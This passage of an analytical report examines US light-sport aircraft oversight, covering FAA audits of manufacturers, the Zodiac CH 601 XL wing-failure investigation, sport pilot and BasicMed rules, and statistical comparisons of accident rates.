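3. They separate minor findings from "eligibility findings", which can cost an aircraft its certificate or a company its ability to sign declarations.
4. The FAA writes to the manufacturer to request corrections and may return to verify them. Once the company has resolved every finding, the FAA sends a letter that closes the audit.

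The FAA compiles the results every year for internal use only, and no later results appear to be public. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the share of manufacturers with adequate evidence has risen since 2009, or whether the programme has worked well.

AOPA's *LSA audit standards could address issues in FAA report* reported in 2010 that companies were responding by drafting their own audit standard to give manufacturers a clear way to establish compliance. Outside audits remain voluntary. The FAA encourages manufacturers to commission them and advises buyers to ask for the reports, so part of the checking falls to customers who may not know how to interpret them.

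### The Zodiac break-ups

The Zodiac CH 601 XL, a two-seat, low-wing airplane, had problems beyond weak records. Aircraft Manufacturing and Design (AMD) sold it factory-built in the light-sport category, and Zenith Aircraft sold it as a kit for amateur builders. By April 2009, six Zodiacs had broken up in flight in the United States and Europe, killing ten people, according to an NTSB press release that Zenith.aero reproduces.

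The NTSB suspected flutter in all six accidents. Flutter is a vibration that airflow amplifies until the structure fails. On the Zodiac it involved the ailerons, the hinged wing panels that roll the airplane. The board urgently asked the FAA to ground the model. It also made seven other recommendations, including one to work with ASTM on standards that would make flutter less likely. AviationPros' *NTSB Asks FAA to Prohibit Further Flight of Light Sport Airplane* lists some of the seven.

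FlightGlobal reported that the board also called the standards "deficient" and asked for stronger requirements on flutter, control forces and the accuracy of airspeed readings. Zenith replied that flutter would not occur if owners adjusted the control cables properly. According to Plane & Pilot's *NTSB Dont Fly Zodiac 601XL*, Mark Rosenker, the board's acting chairman, warned that without a fix more people would die "in airplanes that they believed were safe to fly".

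The FAA formed a special team the same month. Its *Zodiac Special Review Team Report* (2010) found mistakes by the manufacturer and gaps in the standard.

#### Mistakes by the manufacturer

The team estimated that the loads the manufacturer had used to design the wing were 20 to 25 percent too low for a 1,320-pound airplane. The aircraft therefore did not meet the ASTM standard, although the manufacturer had declared that it did. Tests in the Czech Republic and by German authorities supported this conclusion. Several errors contributed:

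- The manufacturer assumed an idealized distribution of lift along the wing, of a kind common in academic work but wrong for showing compliance.
- It assumed 15-gallon fuel tanks in each wing when the standard tanks held 12. The weight of fuel in a wing partly offsets the upward bending from lift, so this error alone understated the bending by about four percent.
- It misread a requirement to combine three-quarters of the maximum bending load with the full twisting load, and reduced both to three-quarters.

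The manufacturer also published too high a manoeuvring speed. At or below this speed, the wing should stall before the load on it exceeds the design limit, which protects the structure if the pilot pulls hard on the stick. Lift grows with the square of speed, so the highest load the wing can generate, in multiples of the airplane's weight, is:

n = (V/Vs)²

Here V is the airplane's speed and Vs is its stall speed in level flight. The Zodiac's limit was 4 g, so its manoeuvring speed should have been twice its stall speed. The FAA team corrected the stall speed to 41 knots, which gives a manoeuvring speed of 82 knots. The manufacturer had published 90 knots. At that speed, a pilot following the handbook could load the wing, which was already too weak, to (90/41)², or about 4.8 g, a fifth over the limit.

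#### Gaps in the standard

Even a manufacturer that complied fully would have had little guidance on some of these dangers. The ASTM standard required the force on the stick to increase with the load on the wing, but it set no minimum force. The Zodiac met this requirement, but when its weight was towards the rear, the stick became so light that a pilot could overload the wing with little effort.

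The standard also set no limit on airspeed error, whereas part 23 then allowed at most five knots or three percent. An error of one mile per hour changed the load on the Zodiac's wing by about 0.1 g at manoeuvring speed. One calibration included a 24-knot correction, which the team considered unusual for such a slow airplane and a sign that the method might be wrong.

The quality standard required few written procedures or records. AMD's build records for the aircraft the team examined omitted the tension of the control cables, and the company had no written procedure for setting it. Only the production manager performed or oversaw that step. Zenith blamed flutter on badly adjusted cables, so the records did not cover the adjustment that Zenith said would keep the airplane safe.

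Of the team's 20 recommendations, 13 concerned the ASTM standards. The team wanted a minimum stick force, a limit on airspeed error, correct formulas for several design speeds and better quality records. It judged one of the standard's requirements, on control forces, to be stricter than part 23's. The FAA was already working with F37 on airspeed calibration, but the team reported before the committee had acted on the full list. The report therefore documents the changes the FAA wanted, and finding out which ones ASTM adopted requires comparing successive editions of a copyrighted standard. The FAA still lists flutter among the subjects that light-sport manufacturers should check with extra care.

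#### A slow response with limited reach

Britain, the Netherlands and Germany grounded the Zodiac in October 2008, although Germany later let it fly within tighter limits. At the time, the FAA attributed the accidents to improper operation, such as flying too fast or too heavy. It did not ground the model when the NTSB asked it to in April 2009. On November 6, another Zodiac broke up in flight. The next day, the FAA recommended in a safety bulletin that owners stop flying their Zodiacs until they had modified them, and AMD issued a mandatory directive for the factory-built version. The FAA stopped issuing new certificates for unmodified Zodiacs on November 12.

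The aircraft that broke up on November 6 was built from a kit, so AMD's directive would not have bound its owner even if the company had issued it months earlier. AVweb's *New Zodiac In-Flight Break-up Shows FAA/NTSB Rift* pointed out this limitation at the time. The FAA team acknowledged that the agency would probably have issued its own binding directive if the Zodiac had held a type certificate, but the 2004 system left directives for light-sport aircraft to their manufacturers.

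The two agencies never fully agreed on the cause. The FAA found no single root cause and emphasized the weak wing, while the NTSB emphasized flutter. In its finding on the November accident, the NTSB concluded that the ailerons had fluttered because the wing was not stiff or strong enough and the ailerons lacked counterbalances.

### Correction without full federal approval

Supporters of the light-sport system reply that it corrected these faults without a return to federal approval of every design. The manufacturer strengthened the Zodiac's wing and balanced its ailerons. Mathieu Heintz, a company vice president and the designer's son, told General Aviation News (2010) that the company did so willingly and went beyond the FAA's recommendations. But the FAA reported that the manufacturer disputed parts of its analysis and stopped testing the new wing about five percent below the load the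 FAA thought necessary, partly because of that dispute and partly because of its test equipment. The wing did not break, but the test bent its attachment bolts.

The 2010 assessment also led to changes, including regular audits and required training for manufacturers' staff. AVweb reported that Dan Johnson, who led the Light Aircraft Manufacturers Association, called the assessment "tough love". According to HeraldNet's *FAA warns sport-plane makers to stop evading rules*, he did not dispute the FAA's findings but said nothing indicated that the planes were unsafe. FlightGlobal reported that in 2009 the FAA's administrator, Randy Babbitt, described the category's accident rates as "very compatible" with those in the rest of general aviation. In its 2023 proposal, the FAA treated the category's safety record as validation of the 2004 approach.

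The audits and the Zodiac case cannot settle whether that confidence is justified. They show in detail how a declaration can go wrong, through a misread clause, a missing record or a signatory who never built the aircraft, but not how often such failures make an aircraft dangerous. The FAA counted more than 100 light-sport designs by early 2010, but it examined the Zodiac's wing closely because Zodiacs were crashing. One bad design among 100 is therefore a minimum, since other weak wings may have gone unnoticed because nobody had yet flown them hard enough. Accident statistics, particularly the share of accidents that start with a design fault, are better suited to measuring how often designs are dangerous.

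The Zodiac case weakens one part of the defence. The system corrected the fault only after people had died, and the FAA then found the errors in the wing loads by reviewing the manufacturer's calculations, without running its own flight test. An independent engineer could have done the same before AMD sold the first aircraft. Type certification would have required such a review, though it doesn't catch every fault either, which is why the FAA also issues safety directives for type-certificated airplanes. A narrower remedy would be to require an outside check of the few calculations that matter most to survival, such as wing loads and flutter, and leave the rest to the manufacturer.

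## Pilot licences and medical checks scaled to risk

The FAA scales its requirements to risk for pilots as well as for aircraft. Someone who accepts tighter limits on passengers, weather and aircraft can qualify with less training and a simpler medical check, and can add some privileges later, one at a time.

### Three levels of certificate

The table shows the main rules for people who fly airplanes for pleasure. A third-class medical certificate is the lowest grade the FAA issues. BasicMed is a simpler alternative that Congress created in 2016.

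| | Sport pilot | Recreational pilot | Private pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum flight time | 20 hours | 30 hours | 40 hours |
| Passengers | One | One | As many as the aircraft may carry, or six under BasicMed |
| Night flight | With an endorsement | No | Yes |
| Weather | At least three miles' visibility, in sight of the ground | Same | Also in cloud, with an instrument rating |
| Airports with control towers | With an endorsement | With an endorsement | Yes |
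| Distance | No set limit within the United States | 50 nautical miles from the departure airport, or more with an endorsement | No set limit |
| Medical requirement | Driver's licence by day; BasicMed or a medical certificate at night | BasicMed or a third-class certificate | BasicMed or a third-class certificate |

A sport pilot therefore needs half the minimum hours of a private pilot, as Aerospace America noted when the FAA announced the 2025 rule. In return, the sport pilot accepts the 21 restrictions listed in eCFR's *What are the privileges and limits of my sport pilot certificate?* Besides those in the table, a sport pilot may not fly for pay or on business, tow anything, or generally climb above 10,000 feet. A sport pilot who shares costs with a passenger must pay at least half. The rules on money and business flying help safety indirectly, since a pilot with a fee or a meeting at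 stake has a reason to take off in doubtful weather.

A driver's licence is weak evidence of fitness to fly, so sport pilots also have to judge their own health. They may not fly if they know, or have reason to know, of a condition that would make it unsafe, as Flying's *First Phase of MOSAIC Arrives, Expands Sport Pilot Privileges* explains. Private pilots who let their medical certificate lapse can use the same arrangement to keep flying by day within the sport pilot limits.

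### Adding one privilege at a time

An endorsement is a signed entry in a pilot's logbook. An instructor trains the pilot in a particular skill and signs when the pilot is competent, which gives the pilot the matching privilege. Sport pilots already needed endorsements to use airports with control towers and to fly aircraft with a top speed above 87 knots in level flight. Sport pilots who trained in faster aircraft generally need an endorsement to fly slower ones too.

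On October 22, 2025, the MOSAIC rule added several privileges, which the FAA's *Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification (MOSAIC)* sets out for pilots:

| New privilege | What a sport pilot needs |
|---|---|
| Night flight | Three hours of night training, with ten takeoffs and full-stop landings and a trip to an airport at least 25 nautical miles away; an endorsement; BasicMed or a medical certificate |
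| Retractable landing gear | Training until an instructor finds the pilot proficient; an endorsement |
| Propellers with manually adjustable pitch | Same as for retractable gear |
| Larger and faster airplanes, with up to four seats | No new endorsement for size alone, but the airplane must stall at 59 knots or less with its flaps retracted |
| Helicopters with simplified flight controls | A practical test with an examiner; training and an endorsement for the specific model |

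The FAA set the hours and landings required for night flight, but for landing gear it set only the required result and let the instructor decide how much training to give. The second approach suits a skill that some pilots learn in an afternoon. It also depends more on the instructor's honesty, because the pilot usually pays the instructor and no examiner checks the work. The instructor is at least a separate person from the candidate, whereas a light-sport manufacturer vouches for its own aircraft.

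The FAA requires an outside examiner for bigger steps, and MOSAIC tightened these rules. For example, a sport pilot qualified only on gliders could previously add airplanes by passing a proficiency check with a second instructor. Adding airplanes or helicopters now requires a practical test, although the FAA's *Sport Pilot* page says the proficiency check is still enough for other types of aircraft.

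The helicopter privilege had no immediate use, because manufacturers still could not claim the simplified-controls designation in July 2026. Every pilot, whatever their certificate, needs training on each model with simplified controls. A pilot who takes the practical test in one gets a certificate limited to that model, and must pass another test in a conventional aircraft to remove the limit. Time in these aircraft generally doesn't count towards the experience required for a higher certificate. These restrictions make sense if the automation does part of the flying, because a pilot could log many hours and never learn to fly without it.

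### Separate limits for pilots and aircraft

Under the 2004 rules, a single definition of "light-sport aircraft" determined both what a manufacturer could sell on its own declaration and what a sport pilot could fly. The FAA could not admit heavier airplanes to the category without also letting pilots with 20 hours of training fly them. MOSAIC separated pilot privileges from aircraft regulations, according to AOPA's *Sport aviation reborn*.

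The sport pilot's 59-knot stall limit is much stricter than the manufacturer's 61-knot limit, because it applies with the flaps retracted and the manufacturer's applies with them extended. Stall speed is inversely proportional to the square root of maximum lift. If flaps raise an airplane's maximum lift by 30 percent and it stalls at 61 knots with them extended, it would stall at 61 × √1.3, or about 70 knots, with them retracted. A manufacturer could certify that airplane in the light-sport category, but a sport pilot could not fly it.

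Sport pilots may now fly several models of the Cessna 172 and Piper Cherokee, four-seat airplanes with FAA type certificates. As EAA's *Sport Pilot FAQs* points out, this doesn't make the Cessna 172 a light-sport aircraft, and its certification and maintenance rules stay the same. A less-trained pilot can therefore fly an airplane whose design the FAA has examined more closely than a light-sport aircraft's. Owners cannot make other airplanes eligible for sport pilots by removing seats or modifying the wing to lower the stall speed, because an airplane must have met the sport pilot limits since its original certification.

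The two limits address different risks. However well a manufacturer tests a wing, a pilot with 20 hours of flight time may still be unable to land the airplane in a crosswind. AI companies separate the two kinds of risk in a similar way when they release a model widely but reserve some of its capabilities for vetted users.

### How BasicMed works

BasicMed took effect on May 1, 2017. It covers private flying in much larger aircraft than a sport pilot may use, and it keeps a doctor's examination. A pilot qualifies in these steps:

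1. The pilot confirms that they have a valid US driver's licence and held an FAA medical certificate at some point after July 14, 2006. The FAA must not have denied, suspended or revoked the most recent one, according to the FAA (2024). Someone who has never held a medical certificate has to get one first.
2. The pilot fills in a health history on a standard checklist.
3. Any state-licensed physician examines the pilot and completes the checklist. The pilot must repeat the examination every 48 months.
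4. The pilot takes a free online medical course, which AOPA's *Basics of BasicMed* says they must repeat every 24 months. The course sends a record of the examination to the FAA.
5. The pilot may then fly at up to 18,000 feet and 250 knots, but not for pay.

For pilots aged 40 or over, a third-class certificate lasts 24 months, so BasicMed halves how often they must see a doctor. It also replaces the FAA's designated medical examiners with doctors who may know the patient better but know less about flying. However, pilots must have held an FAA medical certificate to use BasicMed, so they have all passed the stricter check at least once.

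BasicMed's condition about past denials gives pilots a reason to avoid applying for another FAA medical certificate. A pilot with a worrying symptom loses access to BasicMed if they apply and are denied, but if they don't apply, they can still ask an ordinary doctor to do the BasicMed exam.

Congress set the terms of BasicMed, including the 2024 expansion that raised the maximum takeoff weight from 6,000 to 12,500 pounds and the maximum number of passengers from five to six. The FAA's *Regulatory Updates to BasicMed* (2024) adopted these figures "without interpretation" and without inviting public comment. The agency counted no costs or benefits, reasoning that the law already required the change. The higher weight limit therefore rests on Congress's judgment about risk.

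### Accidents among BasicMed pilots

*Estimated Accident Risk for BasicMed vs. Medically Certified U.S. Pilots* (Mills and Greenhaw, 2021), a study from the FAA's medical institute, compared the accident records of pilots who qualified for BasicMed between May 2017 and December 2019 with those of pilots who received a third-class medical certificate in the same period. It matched both groups to the NTSB's accident database. It excluded pilots whose last certificate was of a higher class, because their logged hours include commercial flying, which is much safer. It also excluded pilots with implausible or missing flight hours.

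| | BasicMed | Third-class certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 28,904 | 95,305 |
| Median age | 67 | 57 |
| Had an FAA waiver for a medical condition | 27.8% | 10.5% |
| Accidents | 190 | 486 |
| Accidents per 100,000 hours | 7.3 | 7.0 |
| Fatal accidents | 41 | 95 |
| Fatal accidents per 100,000 hours | 1.6 | 1.4 |

The study's summary lists 110,400 pilots in the second group, but its detailed figures show that this is the number of medical examinations, and some pilots had more than one.

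The differences in the rates are small enough to be chance. At the third-class group's rate, the BasicMed pilots would have had about 36 fatal accidents instead of 41. Mills and Greenhaw also adjusted for age, sex, flight hours and medical waivers. The adjusted odds ratio was 1.09 for all accidents, where 1 would mean no difference, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.91 to 1.30. For fatal accidents it was 1.05, with an interval of 0.72 to 1.55. The data are compatible with BasicMed pilots having anywhere from 28 percent lower to 55 percent higher odds of a fatal accident.

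BasicMed pilots aged 50 to 59 had significantly higher odds of a fatal accident, but removing a single accident made the result non-significant. One significant result among six age groups is not surprising.

AOPA, which represents aircraft owners and pilots, cites Mills and Greenhaw's study as a sign that general aviation has stayed safe under BasicMed. But Mills and Greenhaw warned readers not to infer that no difference exists, and said only that BasicMed does not seem to attract accident-prone pilots.

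The study's main weakness is that it relies on estimated flight hours. BasicMed pilots do not report their hours to the FAA, so Mills and Greenhaw estimated them from what each pilot had reported at earlier FAA examinations, typically four years before the study ended. If the pilots had since come to fly 20 percent less than estimated, their accident rate would be about 9.2 per 100,000 hours instead of 7.3. The study was also done too early to show the effect of going without FAA examinations. Among BasicMed pilots who crashed, the median time since the last examination was 2.9 years, which is within the five years that a third-class certificate can last.

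According to AVweb's *FAA Report Says BasicMed Hasn’t Raised Accident Risk*, the FAA told Congress in March 2023 that it had found no difference in accident risk through the end of 2019 and that BasicMed had not increased flying activity. That September, Greenhaw and Tvaryanas (2023) re-examined 2017 to 2019 in *Determining if there is a medical vs. human factors/experience risk tradeoff*, sorting accidents and lesser incidents by cause. BasicMed pilots had 3.1 mishaps caused by human factors per 100,000 hours, compared with 5.2 for pilots with third-class medical certificates.

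That result probably overstates the safety of BasicMed pilots. Greenhaw and Tvaryanas had no data on how many hours BasicMed pilots flew, so they assumed that these pilots flew as much as third-class pilots of the same age. By their figures, BasicMed pilots over 80 were four times safer than third-class pilots over 80, but the 2021 study had found nearly equal accident rates for that age group. A lighter medical check can hardly explain a fourfold improvement, so the estimated hours are the more likely cause.

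Their breakdown by cause is more useful. Medical problems caused two of the 214 BasicMed mishaps and 15 of the 2,143 third-class ones, about one percent in each group. If BasicMed had doubled the number of medically caused mishaps, the total would have risen by only about one percent, far too little for the 2021 study to detect. These figures support the view that medical checks prevent few accidents among private pilots, or at least that relaxing them adds few. But overall accident rates are almost no help in judging whether BasicMed makes a pilot more likely to collapse in flight.

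Autopsies offer a more direct test. *Aeromedical hazard comparison of FAA medically certified third-class and medically uncertified pilots* (Ricaurte, Mills and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 467 pilots from accident records and found signs of a medical hazard in 59 percent of those flying without medical certification and 25 percent of those with it. The difference remained significant after adjusting for age. However, only 64 of the pilots were uncertified, and heart disease found at autopsy may not have caused the crash. The FAA's 2023 report to Congress found no such difference between BasicMed and third-class pilots, according to State Aviation Journal's *FAA Report Validates Safety of Basic Med for Private Pilots*. This may be because BasicMed keeps a doctor's examination, which a driver's licence does not require.

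None of these BasicMed comparisons covers the heavier aircraft that Congress added in 2024.

### Accidents among sport pilots

Sport pilots compare less well. *Exploring the Safety of Sport Pilots* (Norris and Skaggs, 2023), another FAA study, examined 2,585 people who earned a sport pilot certificate between 2012 and 2021 and had no higher one. It matched each with a randomly chosen private pilot who had received a certificate in the same month and held a third-class medical certificate, and followed both groups to the start of 2023.

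The sport pilots had 113 accidents and the private pilots had 40. Part of the gap reflected age, since the sport pilots had a median age of 50 and the private pilots 35. After Norris and Skaggs adjusted for age, the sport pilots' risk was still 1.8 times that of the private pilots, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.2 to 2.7.

The private pilots' accidents were more often fatal, 27.5 percent against 18.6 percent for the sport pilots, but the sport pilots had more fatal accidents, 21 against 11 in groups of equal size. Norris and Skaggs suggest that the type of aircraft explains the difference in percentages. This is plausible because faster, heavier airplanes hit harder, but the study did not check which types the pilots flew. With so few accidents, the difference in percentages could also be chance.

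The lack of a medical certificate probably explains little of sport pilots' higher accident risk. Investigators listed a medical factor in only five of the sport pilots' accidents and two of the private pilots', although they can miss such factors. Sport pilots who had once held a medical certificate had accidents almost as often as those who never had, 3.8 percent against 4.5 percent. Sport pilots' age-adjusted risk was 2.8 times that of private pilots for accidents with an aircraft-related cause, the largest statistically significant difference, and 1.8 times for accidents caused by people's actions.

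In 2016 Mills and DeJohn reported a higher accident rate among sport pilots and argued against extending their medical exemption to more pilots. *Aviation Accident Causes Among Sport Pilots* (2018) objected that Mills and DeJohn had not investigated why the sport pilots crashed. The causes that Norris and Skaggs found support that objection, since they point towards aircraft and flying skill more than health.

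Norris and Skaggs had no data on flight hours and could not tell who in either group was still flying. If the sport pilots flew 1.8 times as much as the private pilots, the two groups' risk per hour would be about the same. The study also missed private pilots who had switched to flying under sport privileges, because they can do so without telling the FAA.

Even with perfect records of flight hours, the tiers would be hard to compare because pilots choose their own. Some may choose BasicMed because they expect trouble at an FAA examination, as the high share of past waivers in that group suggests. Others may choose the sport certificate because they have less money or time for training, which could also make them fly less often and get out of practice. Adjusting for age does not remove these differences. Aircraft type may also explain part of any difference between the groups. In the 2021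 BasicMed study, 27.8 percent of the BasicMed pilots' accidents involved home-built aircraft, compared with 11.8 percent of the third-class pilots' accidents.

Almost everyone in Norris and Skaggs's study was limited to the small, light aircraft of the 2004 rules. It is therefore doubtful that their sport pilots represent those who will qualify in future, although Norris and Skaggs are confident that they do. Since October 2025, sport and private pilots have been able to fly the same model of Cessna by day with one passenger. If the FAA recorded each group's hours in that model, researchers could compare the two levels of training without differences in aircraft affecting the results.

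## What accident rates show about the light-sport tier

Estimates of the accident rate for light-sport aircraft range from about the same as for other small aircraft to more than fifteen times as high. The estimates differ mainly because researchers chose different comparison aircraft and estimated flight hours differently. The better-matched comparisons suggest that factory-built light-sport aircraft have about twice as many accidents per hour as other privately flown aircraft. Their fatal accident rate is probably higher too, but fatal accidents are so few that the true rates could be about equal.

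### The FAA's count of accidents and causes

The FAA's *2024 Continued Operational Safety (COS) Report* (2025) covers all known accidents and incidents in factory-built light-sport aircraft from July 2004 to September 2024. The agency counted 96 fatal accidents, which killed 126 people, and 1,058 other accidents and incidents. It attributed 84 of the fatal accidents to the pilot. In the other 12, a fault in design or manufacturing caused the accident or contributed to it:

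| Fault | Fatal accidents | Nonfatal accidents and incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Wing structure | 5 | 0 |
| Wrong or missing information in the pilot's handbook | 4 | 7 |
| Wrong markings on the airspeed indicator | 1 | 2 |
| Design of the seat restraints | 1 | 1 |
| Failure of a shoulder harness | 1 | 1 |

The FAA blames one of the five wing failures on a deliberate, unapproved manoeuvre. Pilots rely on the speeds published in the handbook, so an error like the Zodiac's overstated manoeuvring speed is dangerous.

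The FAA also lists faults that led only to nonfatal events, such as bad canopy latches, broken throttle cables and failed landing gear. In total, it links about 50 events to design or manufacturing. These make up 4 percent of all the accidents and incidents, but about a quarter of the 50 were fatal, compared with 8 percent of events overall.

Some of the 84 fatal accidents that the FAA attributes to pilots may have no established cause. The FAA's chart has only two categories, pilot causes and design or manufacturing faults, with no place for maintenance errors or unknown causes. Yet elsewhere the agency codes 13 of the same 96 accidents as "unknown or undetermined", sometimes alongside other codes.

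The aircraft's design can also contribute to an accident that is blamed on the pilot. Of the 96 fatal accidents, 66 involved loss of control in flight, which depends on the aircraft's handling as well as the pilot's skill. A pilot who pulls too hard on an unusually light stick has made a mistake, but a better design would have made that mistake less likely.

The risk also varies widely within the category. Weight-shift-control aircraft, often called trikes, make up 5 percent of the fleet but had 23 of the 96 fatal accidents. Light-sport airplanes make up 88 percent of the fleet but had only 70. A rate for the whole category therefore probably overstates the danger of its airplanes.

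The count also leaves out aircraft whose owners moved them from the light-sport category to an experimental certificate. Six people had died in such aircraft, which belong to a separate group called experimental light-sport aircraft. That group also includes kits and the heavy ultralights that owners registered after the 2004 rule. The FAA recorded 118 fatal accidents and 145 deaths in the group, but it has little oversight of it.

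### How uncertain the yearly rates are

To turn these counts into rates, the FAA divides them by flight hours, which it estimates from an annual survey of aircraft activity. In 2023, factory-built light-sport aircraft had six fatal accidents in an estimated 354,745 hours:

6 ÷ 354,745 × 100,000 = 1.69 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours

With so few accidents, chance has a large effect on the result. If accidents happen independently and at a steady average rate, the number in a year follows a Poisson distribution:

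P(k) = λᵏe^(−λ) / k!

Here λ is the expected number of fatal accidents per year, and P(k) is the probability of getting exactly k. A count of six gives a 95 percent range for λ of 2.2 to 13.1. At the lower end, six or more accidents would happen in only 2.5 percent of years, and at the upper end, six or fewer would be equally rare. Dividing by the hours flown gives a range of about 0.6 to 3.7 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours, so the upper end is six times the lower.

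The same calculation for each year from 2013 gives:

| Year | Fatal accidents | Estimated hours | Rate per 100,000 hours | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 6 | 173,114 | 3.47 | 1.3–7.5 |
| 2014 | 4 | 165,497 | 2.42 | 0.7–6.2 |
| 2015 | 4 | 190,772 | 2.10 | 0.6–5.4 |
| 2016 | 10 | 186,627 | 5.36 | 2.6–9.9 |
| 2017 | 7 | 209,294 | 3.34 | 1.3–6.9 |
| 2018 | 4 | 186,874 | 2.14 | 0.6–5.5 |
| 2019 | 5 | 188,808 | 2.65 | 0.9–6.2 |
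| 2020 | 3 | 201,615 | 1.49 | 0.3–4.3 |
| 2021 | 4 | 245,156 | 1.63 | 0.4–4.2 |
| 2022 | 9 | 231,068 | 3.89 | 1.8–7.4 |
| 2023 | 6 | 354,745 | 1.69 | 0.6–3.7 |
| All years | 62 | 2,333,570 | 2.66 | 2.0–3.4 |

Even the drop from 3.89 in 2022 to 1.69 in 2023 could be due to chance. The evidence for improvement is a little stronger over a longer period. The rate was 3.4 in the first five years and 2.2 in the last six, a gap that chance alone would produce about one time in ten.

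These ranges do not account for errors in the survey. Estimated hours rose 54 percent between 2022 and 2023, while the registered fleet grew by only 6 percent. Flight schools may have used their aircraft much more, or the survey may have sampled unusually busy owners. If the fleet had flown the same hours in 2023 as in 2022, six accidents would have meant a rate of 2.6. The pooled rate of about 2.7 is a better guide to the category than any single year's rate.

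### Choosing what to compare

Whether 2.7 is high depends on the comparison. *Personal Flying Accident Rates of Selected Light Sport Aircraft* (Mills and DeJohn, 2016) covers only personal flying, which excludes instruction and business trips. *A Comparison of Special Category Light-Sport and Corresponding Type-Certificated Aircraft Safety* (Anderson, Stolzer and Boyd, 2018) tried to match light-sport airplanes with type-certificated ones of similar size. AOPA's *Tough enough to train in?* divided accidents by the number of registered aircraft instead of by hours flown.

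| Source | Period | Light-sport group | Comparison group | Measure | Light-sport | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mills and DeJohn | 2009, 2010, 2012, 2013 | Factory-built and experimental | All other general aviation | Fatal accidents per 100,000 hours of personal flying | 5.2 | 2.6 |
| Mills and DeJohn | Same | Factory-built only | Same | Same | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| Mills and DeJohn | Same | Factory-built only | Same | All accidents per 100,000 hours of personal flying | 26.5 | 12.7 |
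| Anderson and colleagues | 2009–2010 | Factory-built airplanes | Type-certificated airplanes with up to two seats | All accidents per 100,000 hours | 20.2 | 1.3 |
| AOPA | Accidents since 2004, fleet in 2013 | Factory-built | Type-certificated airplanes | Accidents as a share of registered aircraft | 14% | Under 7% |

Mills and DeJohn's best-known result is a fatal accident rate of 5.2 per 100,000 hours for light-sport aircraft, against 2.6 for other aircraft. The light-sport figure combines experimental and factory-built aircraft. Most of the hours came from the experimental ones, which had a rate of 6.0. The factory-built ones had 13 fatal accidents in 343,586 hours, a rate of 3.8. The 95 percent confidence interval for that rate is about 2.0 to 6.5, which includes 2.6, so the data cannot show that factory-built light-sport aircraft had a higher fatal accident rate than other aircraft.

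The evidence is much firmer for accidents of all kinds. Factory-built light-sport aircraft had 91 accidents, at twice the hourly rate of other aircraft. Mills and DeJohn also cite insurance data showing about twice as many claims per year of cover as for general aviation overall, a comparison that doesn't rely on estimated flight hours.

AOPA also found that light-sport aircraft had twice the accident rate of type-certificated airplanes, but only 11 percent of their accidents were fatal, compared with more than 16 percent. Together, these figures mean that about 1.6 percent of light-sport aircraft and 1.1 percent of type-certificated airplanes had a fatal accident. That comparison may understate the risk of light-sport aircraft, because the category began in 2004 and many of its aircraft had flown for only a few years.

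Light-sport aircraft look worse when compared with general aviation as a whole. In *LSA Accident Review*, Paul Bertorelli of Aviation Consumer calculated 1.6 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours for light-sport aircraft and 0.93 for all general aviation. He called the difference marginal because the numbers were so small. His 1.6 matches only the best years in the FAA's data. From 2017 to 2023, light-sport aircraft had 38 fatal accidents in 1.6 million hours, a rate of 2.3. The FAA's *2025 General Aviation Safety Fact Sheet* (2025) gives yearly rates of 0.71 to 0.95 for all general aviation in that period, which are too far below 2.3 for the difference to be due to chance.

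But general aviation as a whole includes corporate jets with professional crews, so personal flying is a closer comparison for light-sport aircraft. Mills and DeJohn's rate of 2.6 for personal flying in other aircraft is almost the same as the 2.7 for light-sport aircraft from 2013 to 2023. However, the periods differ, and the light-sport figure includes instruction, which is usually safer than personal flying.

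### How one study found a fifteenfold gap

Anderson and colleagues reported that light-sport airplanes had more than 15 times the accident rate of comparable type-certificated airplanes. The two groups had almost the same number of accidents between 2009 and 2015 (184 for light-sport and 189 for type-certificated), so the difference in rates comes almost entirely from the difference in hours flown.

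The accident count for the type-certificated group included only airplanes that weighed 1,321 pounds or less and had at most two seats. But the flight hours used to calculate the group's accident rate came from all single-engine piston airplanes with one to three seats, whatever their weight. The Cessna 152, a common two-seat trainer, weighs 1,670 pounds, so its hours were included but its accidents were not, which lowered the group's calculated rate.

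This mismatch is large enough to explain most of the result. For 2016, Anderson and colleagues give 2,105,790 hours for the type-certificated fleet and 186,627 for light-sport aircraft. Dividing similar numbers of accidents by those hours makes the light-sport accident rate about eleven times higher, even if the two groups are equally safe.

Other data confirm that the comparison rate of 1.3 accidents per 100,000 hours is too low. Mills and DeJohn found a rate of 12.7 for personal flying in overlapping years. Even in 2024, after years of improvement, noncommercial airplanes had 4.13 accidents per 100,000 hours, according to AIN's *AOPA Air Safety Institute Reports Lower GA Accident Rates for 2024* (2026). But the light-sport rate of 20.2 looks sound. Anderson and colleagues found that 12.1 percent of light-sport accidents were fatal, which gives 2.4 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours, close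 to the FAA's pooled figure.

The fifteenfold ratio therefore cannot be used to measure relative safety. The study's findings about who crashed and how are more useful because they do not depend on flight hours.

### Training, landings and unfamiliar aircraft

Pilots in the light-sport accidents that Anderson and colleagues examined had half as much experience in the type of aircraft they were flying as pilots in the type-certificated accidents. They also had fewer total hours and were more often students. Landings accounted for 40 percent of the light-sport accidents. In nearly half of those, the pilot misjudged the flare, when the aircraft levels off just above the runway, and in almost a third the pilot lost directional control. Such accidents damage landing gear more often than they kill people, which helps explain why light-sport aircraft compare worse with type-certificated aircraft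 on all accidents than on fatal ones.

Training makes up more of the flying in light-sport aircraft than in other small aircraft, but this explains only part of the gap. AOPA found that instruction made up 36 percent of light-sport flying and 35 percent of light-sport accidents. In type-certificated piston aircraft, instruction made up 27 percent of flying but only 15 percent of accidents. An instructor and a planned lesson normally make a flight safer, but they seem not to have done so in light-sport aircraft. AOPA suggests this may be partly because instructors were unfamiliar with the new models.

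Lower pilot qualifications cannot explain most of the fatal accidents. The FAA found that 21 of the 96 pilots held a sport pilot certificate for the aircraft they were flying. Another 61 were flying on a higher certificate, and 38 of those also had a medical certificate or BasicMed. The remaining 14 were students or had no rating for the aircraft. Making sport pilots train longer would therefore not have affected most of these flights. Determining which group was safest would require knowing how many hours each group flew.

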